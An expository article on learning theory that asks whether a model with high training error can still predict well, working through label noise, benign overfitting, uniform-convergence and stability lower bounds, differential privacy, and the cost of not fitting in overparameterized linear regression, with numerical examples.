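# Can a model that fits its training data badly still predict well? Inductive bias, lower bounds and the open case of neural networks

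## What it means to fit badly and predict well

In supervised learning, a program receives examples with their answers and produces a rule for answering new cases. For example, a bank might have records of 1,000 old loans, each listing the borrower's income, debts and age, and whether the borrower repaid. The 1,000 loans are the sample. Each borrower's figures are an input, and "repaid" or "defaulted" is its label. The learner is the procedure that turns the sample into a rule, and the model is the resulting rule, a function from inputs to predicted labels.

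Training error, or in-sample error, is the model's average loss on the training points, measured against the training labels. A loss is the penalty for a single prediction, usually 1 for a wrong yes-or-no answer and 0 for a right one, or the squared error when the prediction is a number. A model that gets 80 of the 1,000 loans wrong has a training error of 8%. Test error, or out-of-sample error, is the expected loss on fresh points, such as next year's applicants. Practitioners can't observe this expectation, so they estimate it by averaging the loss on data held back from training. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, warns that confusing this estimate with the true test error can hide noise in the test set, reuse of the test data and shifts in the distribution.

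Most learning algorithms work by reducing training error, because this often reduces test error too. Whether a model can do badly on its training points and still do well elsewhere depends a good deal on what "badly" and "elsewhere" mean.

### Preferences, spare parameters and exact fits

Data alone don't determine a function, since infinitely many curves pass through any five points on a graph and differ between them. Inductive bias is a learner's preference among functions beyond what the data determine. It comes from the model's architecture, a penalty, a prior or the training method. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of fitting a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 on x adds 2 to the total and the same coefficient on x¹⁰ adds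 1,024. When the data fall on a straight line, this learner returns the straight line, although it could have returned a much wilder curve. Wilson calls such a preference soft. A learner that permits only straight lines has a hard bias and cannot return a curve, however much data it is given.

A model is overparameterized when it has enough free parameters to fit any labels on the training points. A polynomial of degree nine, for example, has ten coefficients and can pass through any ten points with different x-values, whatever their heights. A model interpolates when it matches every training label, so that its training error is zero. The nearest-neighbor rule interpolates without any coefficients. It gives a new input the label of the closest training input, so each training point gets its own label back unless another training point has the same input.

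When many functions fit the training data perfectly, only inductive bias can determine which one a model learns. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that, among the functions a large neural network can express, those that fit the training set but predict poorly typically outnumber those that fit it and predict well by many orders of magnitude. Wilson argues that good solutions are more common, but he measures the volume of parameter settings, not the number of functions. Both claims can be true if a few simple functions take up most of the parameter space, which would itself be an inductive bias.

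### Benign overfitting

Statisticians long treated an exact fit to noisy data as a defect. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, quote a standard text that dismisses an estimate only because it may interpolate. Experience with neural networks challenged this view. Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, calls it surprising that models complex enough to interpolate random labels still do well on uncorrupted test samples.

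Benign overfitting is the favorable case, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and its test error is still close to the best possible. Belkin and colleagues give a geometric example. Take a triangle, or its analogue in d dimensions, with a training point at each corner. The right answer everywhere inside is 0, but noise has changed one corner's label to 1. Two rules both reproduce that wrong label exactly. The nearest-neighbor rule is wrong on about 1/d of the region. The other rule blends the corner labels linearly and answers 1 only where the blend exceeds one half, so it is wrong only near the mislabeled corner, on 1/2ᵈ of the region. In ten dimensions, the error is about 10% for the nearest-neighbor rule and 0.1% for the blending rule.

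*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from two worse kinds. In tempered overfitting, the prediction is roughly right but the noise clearly hurts it. In catastrophic overfitting, the model interpolates the data and is wrong nearly everywhere else. The usual example of tempered overfitting is nearest neighbor on noisy labels, where with enough data the error is at most twice that of the best possible rule.

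All of this concerns whether fitting the noise makes predictions worse. It doesn't settle whether leaving the noise unfitted makes them worse, which is the question for a model with a high training error.

### Missing the labels, or missing the truth

A model can fit its training data badly because its predictions differ from labels that are wrong. Angluin and Laird (1988) studied the standard version of this problem in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, where each yes-or-no label has the same probability h, below one half, of being flipped.

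Suppose the model's clean error, its error against the correct labels, is e. The model disagrees with the noisy label in two situations: the model is right and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − e)h, or the model is wrong and the label did not flip, which has probability e(1 − h). Adding the two gives

noisy-label error = h + (1 − 2h) × clean error.

With h = 0.3 and a clean error of 0.05, the noisy-label error is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. In a sample of 1,000 loans, 300 labels are wrong, and the model's correct answers on 285 of those loans count as mistakes. The model also gets 35 of the 700 correctly labeled loans wrong. Its training error is therefore 320 out of 1,000, or 32%, even though it is right 95% of the time. More classes change the arithmetic only slightly. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives the formula for c classes, which multiplies the clean error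 by 1 − hc/(c − 1). With ten classes and the same inputs, the noisy-label error is 33.3%.

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the label flips. This is automatically true on fresh points. It is true on the training points only if the learner has not memorized any of the wrong labels. If it has, its training error will be lower than the formula's value.

The noise rate h is often uncertain. A noisy-label error of 32% means a clean error of 5% if h is 0.3, 14% if h is 0.25, and 32% if the labels are all correct. The training error alone does not determine h, but Angluin and Laird showed that, in their setting, one can estimate it knowing only that it is below one half.

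The other way to fit badly is to miss the true function at the training inputs, so that the model is wrong even when compared with the correct labels. It is much less obvious that such a model could predict well. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) constructs a case where one does, calls it benign misfitting, and explains it with noisy sensors. In the example, 800 sensors respond to some physical quantity, each in its own unknown way, and each reading carries noise of variance 2. The training data consist of one reading from each sensor, all taken when the quantity was exactly 1. The model predicts the quantity later by multiplying each sensor's new reading by its old one and averaging over the sensors.

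The rule predicts very well on new readings. Their noise is independent of the training noise, so the products of the two average out, and the expected squared error is 0.01 (for a quantity with mean zero and variance 1). On the training readings, the noise is multiplied by itself, and the squares do not cancel. The rule therefore predicts about 3 where the correct value is 1, a squared error of about 4. Always predicting zero would give an error of only 1. Rescaling the rule to fit the training example exactly shrinks its predictions on new readings to about a third of their proper size and raises its error there to about 0.44.

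All the labels in this example are correct. Someone who knew the sensors' true responses could predict both old and new readings with an error of 0.0025. The learner fits the training data badly because it has to build its rule from the same noisy readings on which its training error is measured.

### Fresh points, or a different world

"Away from the training data" is ambiguous as well. In most of learning theory it means new points from the same distribution, such as other borrowers from the population that supplied the 1,000 loans. It can also mean points from a different distribution, such as borrowers in another country or in a recession.

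Whether a model that fits badly also predicts well can depend on the population it is tested on. Suppose a model is wrong about every self-employed borrower and right about everyone else, and a fifth of the training loans went to the self-employed. Its training error is 20%, and so is its test error on the same population. At a bank that lends only to salaried staff, its test error is zero, because the borrowers it gets wrong are absent. At a bank that lends only to the self-employed, its test error is 100%. One researcher told Communications of the ACM that a mathematically well-defined account of generalization needs samples from some fixed distribution, and that real-world datasets do not work like that. Theorems about fresh points from the training distribution therefore need extra assumptions before they apply to a shifted population.

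Even with one distribution, fresh data must include fresh inputs, not just fresh labels, because interpolating models differ in expected error only at new inputs. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a statistician's online notebook, derives the error when the inputs stay the same and only the noise changes. Under squared loss with noise variance σ², every interpolating model then has an expected error of 2σ², because the old noise it copied adds to the new noise in the labels. The true function has an expected error of σ².

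Test error also depends on how noisy the fresh labels are. The loan model with 32% training error also has 32% test error if the fresh labels are as noisy as the training labels. Its test error is 5% only when measured against clean labels. Much of the apparent paradox in "bad on training, good on test" comes from measuring training error against noisy labels and test error against clean ones.

### The noise floor

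The noise floor is the training error of the true function, which cannot match labels that noise has altered. It is 30% for the loans, and in regression with noise variance σ² it is σ² on average over samples. The true function still has zero test error against clean labels.

So when labels are noisy, the true function can have a high training error and still predict perfectly. The hard question is whether a learner that doesn't know the true function can also predict well with a training error that high.

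A model that fits its training data badly sometimes cannot predict well. Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 unrelated quantities once each and wants to estimate their true values. The true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the instrument adds bell-curve noise of variance 0.01. The average squared distance between the true values and the readings is therefore 0.01, which is the noise floor. The best estimate is the reading divided by 1.01. Its average squared distance from the readings is only about 0.0001, a hundredth of the noise floor, and its squared error against the truth is 0.0099. Shrinking every reading by about 10% instead would move the estimates out to the noise floor, but the error would rise to 0.018, nearly double. The readings are mostly signal, so shrinking them this much removes more signal than noise. The true values are also at the noise floor,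 but only someone who already knew them could tell in which direction to move each reading.

Excess error is test error minus the lowest test error that any permitted method could reach on the same problem. In the laboratory it is 0.018 − 0.0099, or about 0.008. The cost of not fitting is the smallest possible increase in test error for a method whose training error stays above a given level.

If models that don't fit their training data predict much less accurately, that matters in practice. *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) mentions privacy and security as reasons to prefer models that do not memorize their training data, but protecting privacy this way would then mean losing accuracy. The paper also points out that the makers of benchmarks such as the image collection ImageNet often left out examples on which annotators disagreed, so the labels contain little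 noise and a close fit is less risky than it would be on messier data. People also routinely judge a model by its training results. An engineer who sees a 32% training error, or an error worse than that of always answering zero, will probably look for a bug.

### Two kinds of lower bound

A lower bound in this area is a proof that high training error implies high test error. These proofs come in two forms, which rule out different things.

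One form of the argument covers every function in a class. It usually relies on uniform convergence, which guarantees that training and test error are close for all of them. Suppose the two errors differ by at most 2 percentage points and the labels have 30% noise. A model with a training error of 40% then has a noisy test error of at least 38% and, by the formula above, a clean error of at least 20%. This holds however the learner found the model and whichever functions it preferred. But if the class contains the true function, no theorem about every function in the class can show that a training error of 30%, which equals the noise rate, implies bad predictions, because the true function also has that training error. The guarantee also weakens as the class grows. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the classical version requires an enormous amount of data for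 highly overparameterized networks.

The other form applies to every learner, with performance averaged over a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible true functions. The laboratory example has a short proof of this kind. The best estimates lie at a root-mean-square distance of about 0.01 from the readings. Any method that stays 0.1 away from the readings must therefore lie at least 0.09 from the best estimates, which adds at least 0.09², or 0.0081, to its expected error. This is true however the method works, because the proof uses only its distance from the readings. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound of this type for linear regression with more parameters than data points, where optimal prediction requires a training error far below the noise floor.

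A bound over learners can therefore cover training errors that a bound over functions cannot. But it holds only on average, so it does not rule out a learner that beats the average because its built-in preference happens to match the true function. Whether the prior resembles the problems people actually face is a separate question. The sensor example depends on the same distinction, though its proof runs in the opposite direction, from good prediction to bad fit. Ranade and Sahai show that, with suitable numbers of examples, every accurate predictor built as a weighted sum of the training inputs must fit badly. For linear predictors in general, they prove this trade-off only on average over the hidden signal's possible directions, or for the worst direction. They also give a nonlinear method that avoids it.

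## Small model classes and stable training methods

When an inductive bias is so strong that the learner has only a few functions to choose from, its training error is a reliable guide to its test error. Such a learner has little room to fit noise, but if it fits its training data badly, it also predicts badly on fresh points from the same distribution, as long as their labels are as noisy as the training labels.

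The proof uses uniform convergence. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call a training sample ε-representative if training error and test error differ by at most ε for every function in the class. They use this to show that a learner that minimizes training error comes within 2ε of the best test error in the class. But the definition limits the difference in both directions, so it also implies

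test error ≥ training error − ε.

To prove that a model predicts well, one has to exclude functions that do well on the sample and badly elsewhere, and to prove that it predicts badly, one has to exclude the reverse. Bartlett and Long (2021) draw this distinction in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*. They point out that the failure of uniform convergence that Nagarajan and Kolter found in 2019 is an obstacle only to proofs of bad prediction.

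### How large the gap is

If we choose a single function before drawing the sample, and the loss is between 0 and 1, the function's training error is an average of n independent numbers, each with an expected value equal to the test error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the training and test errors differ by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With n = 100,000, the training error is within 0.43 percentage points of the test error for at least 95% of samples.

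A learner chooses its function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every function it might choose. If the class H contains |H| functions, the probability that at least one of them misses by more than ε is at most |H| times as large, or 2|H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

gap = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n ).

The bound depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm, so a class can contain an enormous number of functions and still count as small. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest a rough count based on the fixed number of bits a computer uses to store each parameter. A model with ten 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2³²⁰ different functions, or about 10⁹⁶. The natural logarithm of 2³²⁰ is 221.8, and ln(2/0.05) adds 3.7. Dividing the sum by 200,000 and taking the square root gives a gap of about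 0.034. So for at least 95% of samples, a ten-parameter model with 30% training error has a test error of at least 26.6%, however the learner found it.

With ten million parameters, the same formula gives a gap of about 33, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The gap already reaches 0.30 at a little over 800 parameters, and a training error of 30% then no longer implies anything about the test error. Bringing the gap for ten million parameters back to 0.034 would take about 98 billion training points.

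Counting bits has an obvious flaw, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David acknowledge: the answer depends on how the computer stores numbers. Storing the same ten parameters in 64 bits raises the gap from 0.034 to 0.047, although the model's predictions hardly change. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, avoids this. It is the largest number of points to which the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. For a class with VC dimension d, a standard form of the bound is

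gap = √( 8 (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n ),

where e is about 2.718. A rule that answers yes when a weighted sum of ten inputs is positive has a VC dimension of ten. Its gap at n = 100,000 is 0.095, so 30% training error means at least 20.5% test error. The constants are worse than in the finite formula, but the parameters can now be any real numbers.

The VC dimension also shows that no better way of counting parameters would make the bound useful for large networks. An overparameterized class can fit any labels on the n training points, so its VC dimension is at least n, and the formula then gives a gap of more than 3.6. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David report that, for yes-or-no problems, uniform convergence is both necessary and sufficient for a class to be learnable under every distribution. A guarantee for a class this large therefore has to use something else, such as how the learner chooses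 a model from the class or what kind of data it is given.

When the class is small and the learner has minimized its training error, the conclusion is stronger. No function in the ten-parameter class has a training error below 30%, so every function in it has a test error of at least 26.6%. Neither more data nor better optimization can help. Either the class contains no good function or the labels are noisy, and we can't tell which from the bound.

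### Swapping one training point

Uniform convergence ignores how the learner chooses among functions. A different argument depends entirely on that choice and ignores the size of the class. Suppose the learner returns the function f that minimizes

total training loss + penalty(f),

where the penalty depends on the function alone and not on the data. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of a neural network's squared weights, is an example. The penalty may be infinite for some functions, which amounts to forbidding them, so the setup includes hard biases as well as soft ones.

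Let S be a training sample that contains the point z, and let S′ be the same sample with a fresh point z′ in place of z. The learner returns f from S and f′ from S′. Because f is the best choice on S, its total there is no higher than that of f′. Because f′ is the best choice on S′, its total there is no higher than that of f. Add the two inequalities. The penalties and the losses on all the shared points appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

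loss of f on z + loss of f′ on z′ ≤ loss of f′ on z + loss of f on z′.

On the left, each function meets the point it trained on. On the right, each meets the point it has never seen. Since z and z′ come from the same distribution, averaging over all samples turns both terms on the left into the expected training loss and both terms on the right into the expected test loss. Therefore

expected test loss ≥ expected training loss.

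The proof requires neither a small model class nor convexity, the bowl-like shape that makes a loss easy to minimize and that the losses of neural networks lack. The inequality therefore holds even for an idealized network with ten million parameters, provided that training finds the exact minimum. Uniform convergence gave no information about such a network. The network cannot predict better on average than it fits its training data, however strong the preference built into the penalty.

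Both parts of the argument are standard. Sutherland (2023), in *Stability, Regularization, and Convex Problems*, writes the difference between test and training loss as the effect of swapping one point. She also derives the two-function inequality above while proving an upper bound for convex problems. Her proof uses convexity only after that step, so combining the inequality with the swap formula gives the lower bound without assuming convexity.

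Carnegie Mellon University's *Homework 2* (2014) has students prove the result for ordinary least squares by swapping the whole sample at once. No line fits the test set better than one trained on it. On average, that line's error on the test set equals the original line's error on the training set, since the two sets come from the same distribution. So the original line's average error is at least as high on the test set as on the training set. The same proof works with a penalty, because the two fitted functions have the same expected penalty.

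Course notes from the University of Washington (2026) give the intuition that a method will probably have less error on a point it saw in training than on a new one. If the method minimizes training error exactly, its error is provably no higher on training points than on new points, on average.

To illustrate the inequality, suppose a learner estimates an unknown number from ten measurements with noise of variance 1. It picks the estimate w that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the measurements plus a penalty on w². The table gives the expected training error and test error, where the test error is measured on a fresh measurement with the same noise.

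| Penalty | True value 0: training error | True value 0: test error | True value 3: training error | True value 3: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 1.100 | 0.900 | 1.100 |
| 10w² | 0.925 | 1.025 | 3.175 | 3.275 |
| Strong enough to force w = 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 10.000 | 10.000 |

The test error is never below the training error. When the true value is 0, the methods that fit worse predict better, because the penalty pulls estimates toward the true value. With w forced to 0, the learner has the worst fit of the three and zero excess error. When the true value is 3, the same pull toward 0 makes predictions much worse. The exchange argument compares a method's test error only with its own training error, not with another method's test error. It therefore gives no lower bound on excess error and can't show that fitting the data more closely would have helped.

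### What the exchange argument requires

Exact minimization is a demanding condition. Suppose training stops when the average loss plus the penalty's share per training point is still η above its global minimum. The whole-sample version of the argument then gives only

expected test loss ≥ expected training loss − η,

where η is the average shortfall over samples. For an overparameterized network with no penalty, the global minimum is zero, because the network could have fitted every label. If its training loss is 0.3, then η is also 0.3, and the inequality says only that the test loss is at least zero. The argument has force when a penalty keeps the training loss high. It has none when training simply stopped early.

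The penalty must also be independent of the data. For example, a learner might see three fair coin flips and have to predict either heads every time or tails every time. If its penalty is minus twice the number of those flips it gets wrong, it minimizes the sum of its errors and the penalty by getting as many wrong as possible. Its expected training error is then 75%, and its test error is 50%. That penalty is artificial, but data-dependent penalties do occur in practice. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (Aminian, Bu and colleagues, 2022) mentions dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and which other researchers have modeled as a data-dependent penalty.

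Both sides of the inequality must use the same loss. Most classifiers minimize cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. A model that gives every correct label a probability of 0.51 makes no mistakes, but its cross-entropy is about 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 of random guessing. So a high test cross-entropy doesn't imply a high test error rate.

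The training and test data must also come from the same distribution, including the noise in the labels, so the loan model with 32% training error is not a counterexample. Ranade and Sahai's sensor rule fails two of the conditions because it does not minimize a penalized training loss and its later readings come from a different distribution than its training readings.

The inequality holds on average over samples. In the table's last row with true value 0, the expected training and test errors are equal, but if the noise follows a bell curve, the training error exceeds the test error in about 44% of samples.

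### Training with randomness

Some methods deliberately leave the training loss above its minimum without adding a penalty. The Gibbs algorithm, which Aminian and colleagues analyze, draws a model at random, with probability proportional to the model's prior probability times exp(−γ × training loss). At γ = 0 the algorithm ignores the data, and as γ grows it approaches exact minimization. A low γ therefore produces models that fit badly.

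Aminian and colleagues prove an exact formula for this algorithm:

expected test loss − expected training loss = I/γ.

Here I is the symmetrized information between the sample and the chosen model, which measures how strongly the model depends on the sample. It is zero when the two are independent and positive otherwise, so the expected test loss is again at least the expected training loss. The formula holds for any non-negative loss, even when the training points are not independent.

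This result covers some cases that the exchange argument does not. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics trains a model by taking small downhill steps and adding random noise to each. Under certain conditions on the loss, and after enough steps, its output is close to a draw from the Gibbs distribution. A large network trained this way can have a high training loss even without a penalty term, and to the extent that the approximation holds, its expected test loss is no lower. Ordinary training with early stopping has no such guarantee.

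The formula also shows that the difference can be very small for a model with few parameters. When a model with d parameters contains the true distribution and the learner maximizes likelihood, the difference approaches d/n as n grows. With ten parameters and 100,000 points, it is about 0.0001 in log loss. The gap of 0.034 from uniform convergence is for a different loss, but it is much larger partly because it has to cover the worst function in the class.

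A data-dependent penalty adds another term to the formula. For example, if the penalty pulls the model toward an estimate the learner has already computed from the same sample, the difference shrinks in proportion to how closely the two vary together. The difference is then no longer certain to be positive, as in the coin-flip example.

### Stable methods

A method's training error is informative if no single training point has much influence, even if the method doesn't minimize anything. By Sutherland's swap formula, which holds for every learning method, the expected difference between test and training loss equals the average change in the loss on a training point when a fresh point replaces it in the sample.

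A method is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one training point never changes the expected loss on any point by more than β. The swap formula then implies that the expected test and training losses differ by at most β, so

expected test loss ≥ expected training loss − β.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) cites *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) for this link between stability and average test performance. A stable method need not be accurate. Sutherland gives the example of a method that always predicts zero. No training point affects its predictions, so its expected training and test errors are equal, even if both are large.

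A training method can be stable even when uniform convergence gives no bound. Kernel ridge regression, for example, is a penalized method for fitting curves that can use a model class with infinite VC dimension. For penalized methods with a convex loss, Sutherland derives a stability constant of 4ρ²/(λn), where ρ limits how fast the loss changes as the model changes and λ is the strength of the penalty. With ρ = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the constant is 0.004, so an expected training loss of 0.30 implies an expected test loss of at least 0.296. The exchange argument gives a slightly better bound of 0.30, because these methods minimize exactly. Stability is more useful for lower bounds when a method does not reach a minimum.

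Gradient descent is one such method. *Beyond Lipschitz* (2022) studies the version that uses the whole training set at every step, for smooth losses. It gives a bound on the difference between training and test loss that is small when changing one training point moves the final parameters only a little and the training loss ends close to its minimum.

Guarantees for a single sample are harder to get than guarantees on average. For a loss between 0 and 1, Sutherland's version adds (2nβ + 1) × √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the stability constant β. At n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, a β of 0.004 gives a total of about 3.1, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1, while a β of 1/n gives 0.012. She states an upper bound on test loss, but the same proof works for a lower bound. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy later showed that a β of about 1/√n is enough for deterministic methods, apart from logarithmic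 factors.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a strong form of stability designed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A randomized method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, when any one record is replaced, the new probability of every set of outcomes is at most exp(ε) times the old one, plus δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. These symbols do not refer here to the gap and failure probability used earlier.

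Dwork and colleagues show what this means for a loss between 0 and 1. At any given point, the expected loss after training on S is at most exp(ε) times the expected loss after training on S′, plus δ, whenever S and S′ differ in one record. Now choose the point to be the training record that S contains and S′ lacks. Averaged over samples, the loss after training on S is the training loss. The loss after training on S′ is a test loss, because that model never saw the record. So the expected training loss is at most exp(ε) times the expected test loss, plus δ. Rearranging gives

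expected test loss ≥ exp(−ε) × (expected training loss − δ).

If the training error is 30%, δ = 0.00001 and ε = 0.1, the expected test error is at least 27.1%. Dwork and colleagues state the average result in additive form, where expected training and test error differ by at most exp(ε) − 1 + δ, which lowers the guarantee to 19.5%. With ε = 1, the multiplicative form still gives a lower bound of 11.0%, while the additive form gives no useful bound. As in the exchange argument, the labels on fresh points must be as noisy as those in training, and the result does not bound excess error.

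This inequality holds for any inductive bias, whatever the architecture, penalty, training procedure or number of parameters, as long as the whole procedure is private. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version for single samples when δ = 0. By that theorem, a method with ε = 0.017 and 100,000 training points has a gap of at most 0.034 with 95% probability. This is the same bound as for the ten-parameter class, but with no limit on the size of the model.

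Single-sample guarantees are much harder to obtain when δ is positive. The corresponding theorem by Dwork and colleagues needs a δ of about 10⁻⁴⁴ to keep the gap below 0.2 with 95% probability. They credit Bassily and colleagues with improving this dependence exponentially. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) still describes positive δ as the more difficult case, and its bound assumes that ε is at most 0.5.

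A weaker kind of privacy is enough to bound the expected loss. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018) studies systems that keep the model secret and release only predictions, each of which must be private on its own. It finds that the expected loss on fresh points is at most exp(ε) times the expected training loss, the same factor as for a fully private model. The privacy condition is symmetric, so swapping a record also gives the reverse bound, that the expected training loss is at most exp(ε) times the expected loss on fresh points. The weaker definition is a disadvantage only for bounding how much the loss varies between samples.

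The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on the privacy level ε. Strong privacy usually reduces accuracy, so researchers who train large networks often settle for values of ε around 8. Since exp(−8) is about 0.0003, a training error of 30% then guarantees only that the expected test error is at least 0.01%. Collecting more data doesn't improve this bound, because the inequality doesn't contain n. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) makes the same point in general terms, that differential privacy by itself guarantees that test and training error converge only if ε shrinks as the sample grows. Privacy at ε = 8 is too weak to rule out a network with 30% training error and almost no test error, though this doesn't show that such a private network exists.

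## Linear regression with more parameters than data

When the labels contain little noise, the theorem of Cheng and colleagues on linear regression with more coefficients than data points shows that a method would have predicted better if it had fitted its data more closely. The bounds for small classes, penalized methods and private methods cannot show this.

### The regression problem

Suppose a hospital takes 2,000 measurements of each of 1,000 patients and wants to predict blood pressure as a weighted sum of the measurements. The model is

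y = Xθ + w,

where y lists the n = 1,000 recorded blood pressures, X is the table of measurements with n rows and d = 2,000 columns, θ contains the d unknown weights, and w is noise with variance σ² in each label. The ratio d/n is called γ, here 2. Because γ is above 1, some choice of weights fits any set of labels exactly.

The theorem describes the limit in which n and d both grow and d/n tends to γ. In its simplest version, the entries of X are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the prior, the weights in θ are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the prior favors no direction. It can be, for example, an independent bell curve for each weight or a uniform distribution over all vectors of length 1. The signal in each label then has variance 1, so with σ² = 0.01 the noise variance is 1% of the signal variance.

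Training error here is the average squared distance between the predictions and the noisy training labels. Test error is the expected squared distance between the prediction for a new patient from the same population and that patient's noise-free value. Both are averaged over the noise and the prior. Always predicting zero gives a training error of 1.01 and a test error of 1.

Cheng and colleagues define the cost of not fitting, a phrase that *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) had used for a classification problem, as

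Cost(ε) = (lowest test error of any method with training error ≥ ε²) − (lowest test error of any method).

The requirement applies to a method's average training error, so the cost also covers methods that stay above ε² on every dataset.

### The best method fits far below the noise floor

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

‖y − Xθ‖² + penalty × ‖θ‖²,

which is the sum of squared training errors plus a charge for large weights. The best penalty for this problem is dσ², or 20 for the hospital if σ² = 0.01. When the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, this ridge solution is the posterior mean, the average of all possible θ weighted by how probable each is given the data. No method has a lower expected squared error.

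The list of n labels can be split into components along n perpendicular directions, one for each eigenvalue s of the matrix XXᵀ/d. In a direction with eigenvalue s, the signal has variance s and the noise has variance σ². Ridge regression leaves a fraction σ²/(s + σ²) of the labels' component in that direction unfitted. For s = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the fitted value is the component divided by 1.01, just as the laboratory in the first section divided its readings by 1.01. The direction's contribution to the training error is the square of the unfitted fraction times the component's variance, s + σ², which equals σ⁴/(s + σ²). When the noise is small, this is far below σ².

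When a regression has fewer coefficients than data points, the best fit has a training error close to the noise variance σ². Least squares with 10 coefficients and 1,000 patients has an expected training error of 0.99σ², because 100 patients per coefficient are enough to average out most of the noise in the estimates. With 2,000 coefficients and the same patients, each label adds a separate direction, and the other labels can't be used to check it. The learner can only choose how much of each component to fit. If 99% of a component's variance is signal, the best choice is to fit nearly all of it, including the noise.

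### Forcing a worse fit

The proof begins with methods that are linear in the labels. These have the form θ̂ = Ay, where θ̂ is the vector of estimated weights and the matrix A may depend on X in any way but not on y. Ridge regression is one example. Averaging over the prior and the noise gives

test error = (1/d)‖AX − I‖² + σ²‖A‖²,

training error = (1/nd)‖XAX − X‖² + (σ²/n)‖XA − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² adds up a matrix's squared entries. In each line, the first term comes from the signal and the second from the noise.

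The problem is to minimize the first expression while keeping the second at or above ε². Both are quadratic in the entries of A, but the problem is not convex, because the midpoint between two permitted choices of A may fit too closely to be permitted itself. The usual way to handle a constraint is to replace it with a penalty for violating it. Strong duality means that, with the right penalty, the new problem has the same optimum as the original. Nonconvex problems often lack this property, but problems with a quadratic objective and a single quadratic constraint have it, as long as some choice of A puts the second expression strictly above ε². Finding the shortest way out of an oval room is a similar problem. The space outside the room isn't convex, but the answer is the nearest point on the wall.

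Solving the priced problem gives

A(ρ) = [I − ρσ²(I − (ρ/d)XᵀX)⁻¹] (XᵀX + dσ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ,

where ρ is zero when the constraint has no effect and grows as it becomes stricter. The part after the square brackets is ridge regression, and at ρ = 0 the bracket is just the identity. For larger ρ, the method is a modified ridge regression whose unfitted fraction in each direction is the ridge fraction divided by 1 − ρs. The extra misfit is therefore greatest where s is largest. In those directions, a change in the weights that adds a given amount of test error moves the predictions on the training points furthest, so they are the cheapest place to fit badly.

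The eigenvalues s depend on the random table X. The Marchenko-Pastur law, a standard theorem about large random matrices, makes them predictable. As n and d grow, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d settle into a fixed distribution H between

λ₋ = (1 − 1/√γ)² and λ₊ = (1 + 1/√γ)².

For γ = 2, these limits are 0.086 and 2.91. Sums over eigenvalues become integrals over H, so that, in the limit,

training error = ∫ σ⁴ / [(1 − ρs)²(s + σ²)] dH(s),

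cost = (ρ²/γ) ∫ σ⁴s / [(1 − ρs)²(s + σ²)] dH(s).

The required training error determines ρ through the first equation, and the second equation then gives the increase in prediction error. The result holds with probability one over the random tables X, so it isn't limited to unusually favorable measurements.

### The threshold and the cost above it

Setting ρ = 0 gives the training error of the best ridge regression, which is the threshold

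ε_σ² = ∫ σ⁴/(s + σ²) dH(s) ≈ σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − 1/γ),

where the approximation leaves out terms that are small compared with σ⁴. If the required training error is below this threshold, the cost is zero, because the best ridge regression already meets the requirement. Above the threshold, the cost is positive.

For γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, the approximation gives 0.0001/0.51 ≈ 0.000196, and the exact integral gives 0.000192. The noise floor is 0.01, about fifty times higher. The best method's predictions typically differ from the training labels by about 0.014, although the noise in those labels is typically about 0.1.

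Solving the two equations for the same γ and σ² gives the following minimum costs.

| Training error at least | Relative to the noise floor | Cost of not fitting | Lowest possible test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00019 | 1/52 | 0 | 0.5096 |
| 0.001 | 1/10 | 0.00013 | 0.5097 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0017 | 0.5113 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.527 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.681 |

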